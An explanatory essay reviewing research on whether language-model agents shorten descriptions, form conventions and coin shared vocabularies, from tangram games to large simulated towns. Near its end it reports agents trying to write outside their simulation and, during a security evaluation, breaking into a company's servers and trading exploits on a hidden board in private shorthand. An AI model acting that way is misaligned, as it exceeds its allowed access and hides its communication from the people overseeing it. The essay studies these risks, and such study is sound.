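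### Ninety-five per cent, and no nicknames

People who keep describing the same odd shapes to each other soon shorten their descriptions, so "the one that looks like an amber dinosaur" becomes "the dinosaur". Psychologists call two partners' agreement on how to describe something a conceptual pact. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models that can see images form such pacts too. They compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 pairs of people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment.

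Both players see a board of 20 tangram pieces. One of them, the informant, also sees which piece is the target and describes it to the other, the guesser. A correct guess earns 1 point and the players swap roles, while a wrong guess loses 2 points and the round continues. The agents can't click on a piece, so each piece has a two-letter tag that the guesser uses to answer and the informant must not mention.

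| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Turns per win, first 20 rounds | 3.93 | 2.03 |
| Turns per win, whole session | 2.56 | 2.03 |
| Words per turn | about 7 | about 59 |
| Descriptions late in the session, as a share of their starting length | about 30% | about 90% |

The agents' steady number of turns is weak evidence by itself. Each round needs a description and a reply from the guesser, so the agents' two turns were near the minimum from the start. The length of the descriptions is much better evidence. People ended up with labels like "the batman", while the agents kept giving exhaustive geometric descriptions.

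To check whether the agents' wording depended on their history together, Wang and colleagues built artificial pairs by matching a round from one pair with a round from another pair about the same target, at a similar point in the session. If partners develop their own labels, artificial pairs should share less wording than real ones. For people, the overlap nearly vanished, with only 14 shared expressions in 204 rounds. The agents shared wording in 98% of turns in both real and artificial pairs. In cross-play, agents trained from scratch usually fail to communicate with a new partner. GPT-5 agents can change partners freely because their common vocabulary comes from the model's training.

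Wang and colleagues recognise a weakness in the overlap measure. Two players who each write 59 words about the same shape will almost certainly share some, so a few private labels could go unnoticed among the common words.

The 95% success rate may also be misleading. The agents won 860 of 905 rounds, and their 45 losses equal the number of pairs. A wrong guess doesn't end a round, but a session stops as soon as the informant writes the forbidden tag. It looks as though each pair lost once, in its last round, when the informant wrote the tag. If so, the 95% mostly measures how long the informants avoided writing it. The stopping rule would also explain why failures came late in the sessions, which Wang and colleagues attribute to agents making poor use of their shared history.

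The tag is in a sense the shortest name available, but the rules forbid using it. GPT-4o, an older model, wrote the tag so often in hard rounds that the researchers dropped the model from the experiment. Agents trained from scratch find shortcuts by chance, but a model that can read will use any helpful text it sees, so designers have to check every label on the screen.

### Did the agents have a reason to be brief?

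Wang and colleagues did not penalize length, since they wanted to see whether agents given the same instructions as people would shorten their descriptions unprompted. By the inequality, agents have no reason to shorten them under these rules, because a shorter description gains nothing and risks a wrong guess, which loses 2 points.

The people had reasons to keep their descriptions short that the instructions didn't mention. Their sessions lasted 15 minutes and each correct guess earned a point, so a pair that spent less time on each shape could play more rounds. They averaged 78 rounds, or one every 11 or 12 seconds. Speaking also takes effort, and repeating a long description is tedious. The agents played by the same rules but had no such reasons to be brief.

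The agents also had few chances to use a nickname. Their sessions stopped at the first leaked tag, so a pair referred to a given piece 1.72 times on average, against 3.93 for people. That makes $N$ less than two in the inequality. Even if words had been penalized, agreeing on a label would hardly have been worthwhile when the agents would use it less than once more on average. Wang and colleagues answer that people shorten their descriptions at the first repetition, while agents barely do. That supports their claim that the two groups behave differently, but not the conclusion that the agents can't form pacts.

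Other work that Wang and colleagues cite suggests that models lack an incentive to shorten their messages. Hua and Artzi (2024) found that models understand a partner's increasingly short messages without shortening their own. Vaduguru and colleagues (2026) got models to form conventions, but only with training that rewarded both success and brevity.

### Made-up words

Researchers can also replace English with an artificial language. In one line of experiments, players learn made-up words for a set of stimuli, then use them in a reference game, taking turns as speaker and listener. The words initially have no internal structure, so learning one doesn't help players learn another. Each pair consists of two people, two language models, or one of each.

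All three kinds of pair developed vocabularies that let them communicate reliably. The languages that suited the models differed subtly from those that suited people, and mixed pairs produced vocabularies closer to the human ones. Pairs of models turned the unstructured words into more regular ones, much as people do.

The results were less humanlike when each generation of models learned from the output of the one before. The languages became easier to learn, but some degenerated, with one word covering several meanings, which made them worse for communication. Human languages seem to balance ease of learning with clarity because people need both to learn them and to be understood. The degenerate vocabularies may therefore mean that the models were under too little pressure to be understood. A listener's wrong guess lowers the score, but if the model's weights are fixed, the score matters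 only as far as the model uses it when choosing the next word.

### What the three designs show together

| | Alien patient | Tangrams | Made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language at the start | English | English | Unstructured labels |
| Who holds private knowledge | Both agents | The informant | The speaker |
| What a long message costs | The patient's health | Nothing | Little, since the words are labels |
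| How agents can agree on words | Postmortem between rounds | During play | Learning the labels, then playing |
| What happened | Codes that people can't read | Long English descriptions | Regular words, sometimes too few |

In all three cases, agents had private knowledge that mattered to the listener, and they communicated. Their messages came to look different, and the differences follow the pressures on the agents fairly closely. Agents dropped English when long messages were penalized and they could agree on something shorter, and kept it when long messages weren't penalized. When the task favoured vocabularies that were easy to learn, the agents developed them, but the words sometimes lost meaning.

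The comparison can't show that the charge per word alone made the difference, because the games also differ in the models, the number of repetitions, the subject matter and the opportunity to talk between rounds. GPT-5 may have been too weak to invent a code, since the agents in *GlossoGen* needed the most capable models to do so. *GlossoGen* itself provides stronger evidence because it varied the conditions while keeping the task the same. A tangram game with a charge per word, a postmortem and enough rounds for each piece to come up ten times would show whether the same agents start to use short names like "the batman".

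### Names nobody asked for

Some researchers apply pressure for brevity on purpose. *When LLMs Develop Languages* has several language models devise compact notations for reasoning, whether or not people can read them, and keeps the notations that lead to correct answers in fewer tokens. This pressure works through selection, as evolution did with Floreano's robots, so no single model has to respond to it.

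Agents also coin expressions without any explicit pressure to do so. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, describes Emergence World, in which researchers watched eight small groups of agents for days or weeks at a time. Agents in one group began calling outside reviewers "cold hands". Agents in another group used "the ledger remembers" to warn that an agent's earlier conduct could be held against it. Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. The phrases are made of English words, but a newcomer would need someone to explain them.

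*AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, which traced new names through 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few caught on. Shorter names did better in the towns and on the social network. The names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals, which many agents have to mention repeatedly. The inequality would predict names for such things, since $N$ is large and a name saves a description every time. Naming also surged in one town after its agents tried to write outside the simulation.

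In follow-up experiments, separate populations settled on different names for objects with no distinguishing features, so the names didn't simply come from the models' shared training. Agents mostly picked up names they had seen often and that came from nearby agents. But useless names would spread this way as easily as useful ones, so the records don't show how many of these names helped anybody.

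Developers check what agents are doing by reading their messages, so they care whether such codes stay readable. Schmidt Sciences warns that an opaque language would make collusion and cheating harder to detect, and would prevent a person from taking an agent's place in the team. During a security evaluation in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and shared exploits on a hidden message board in their own shorthand.
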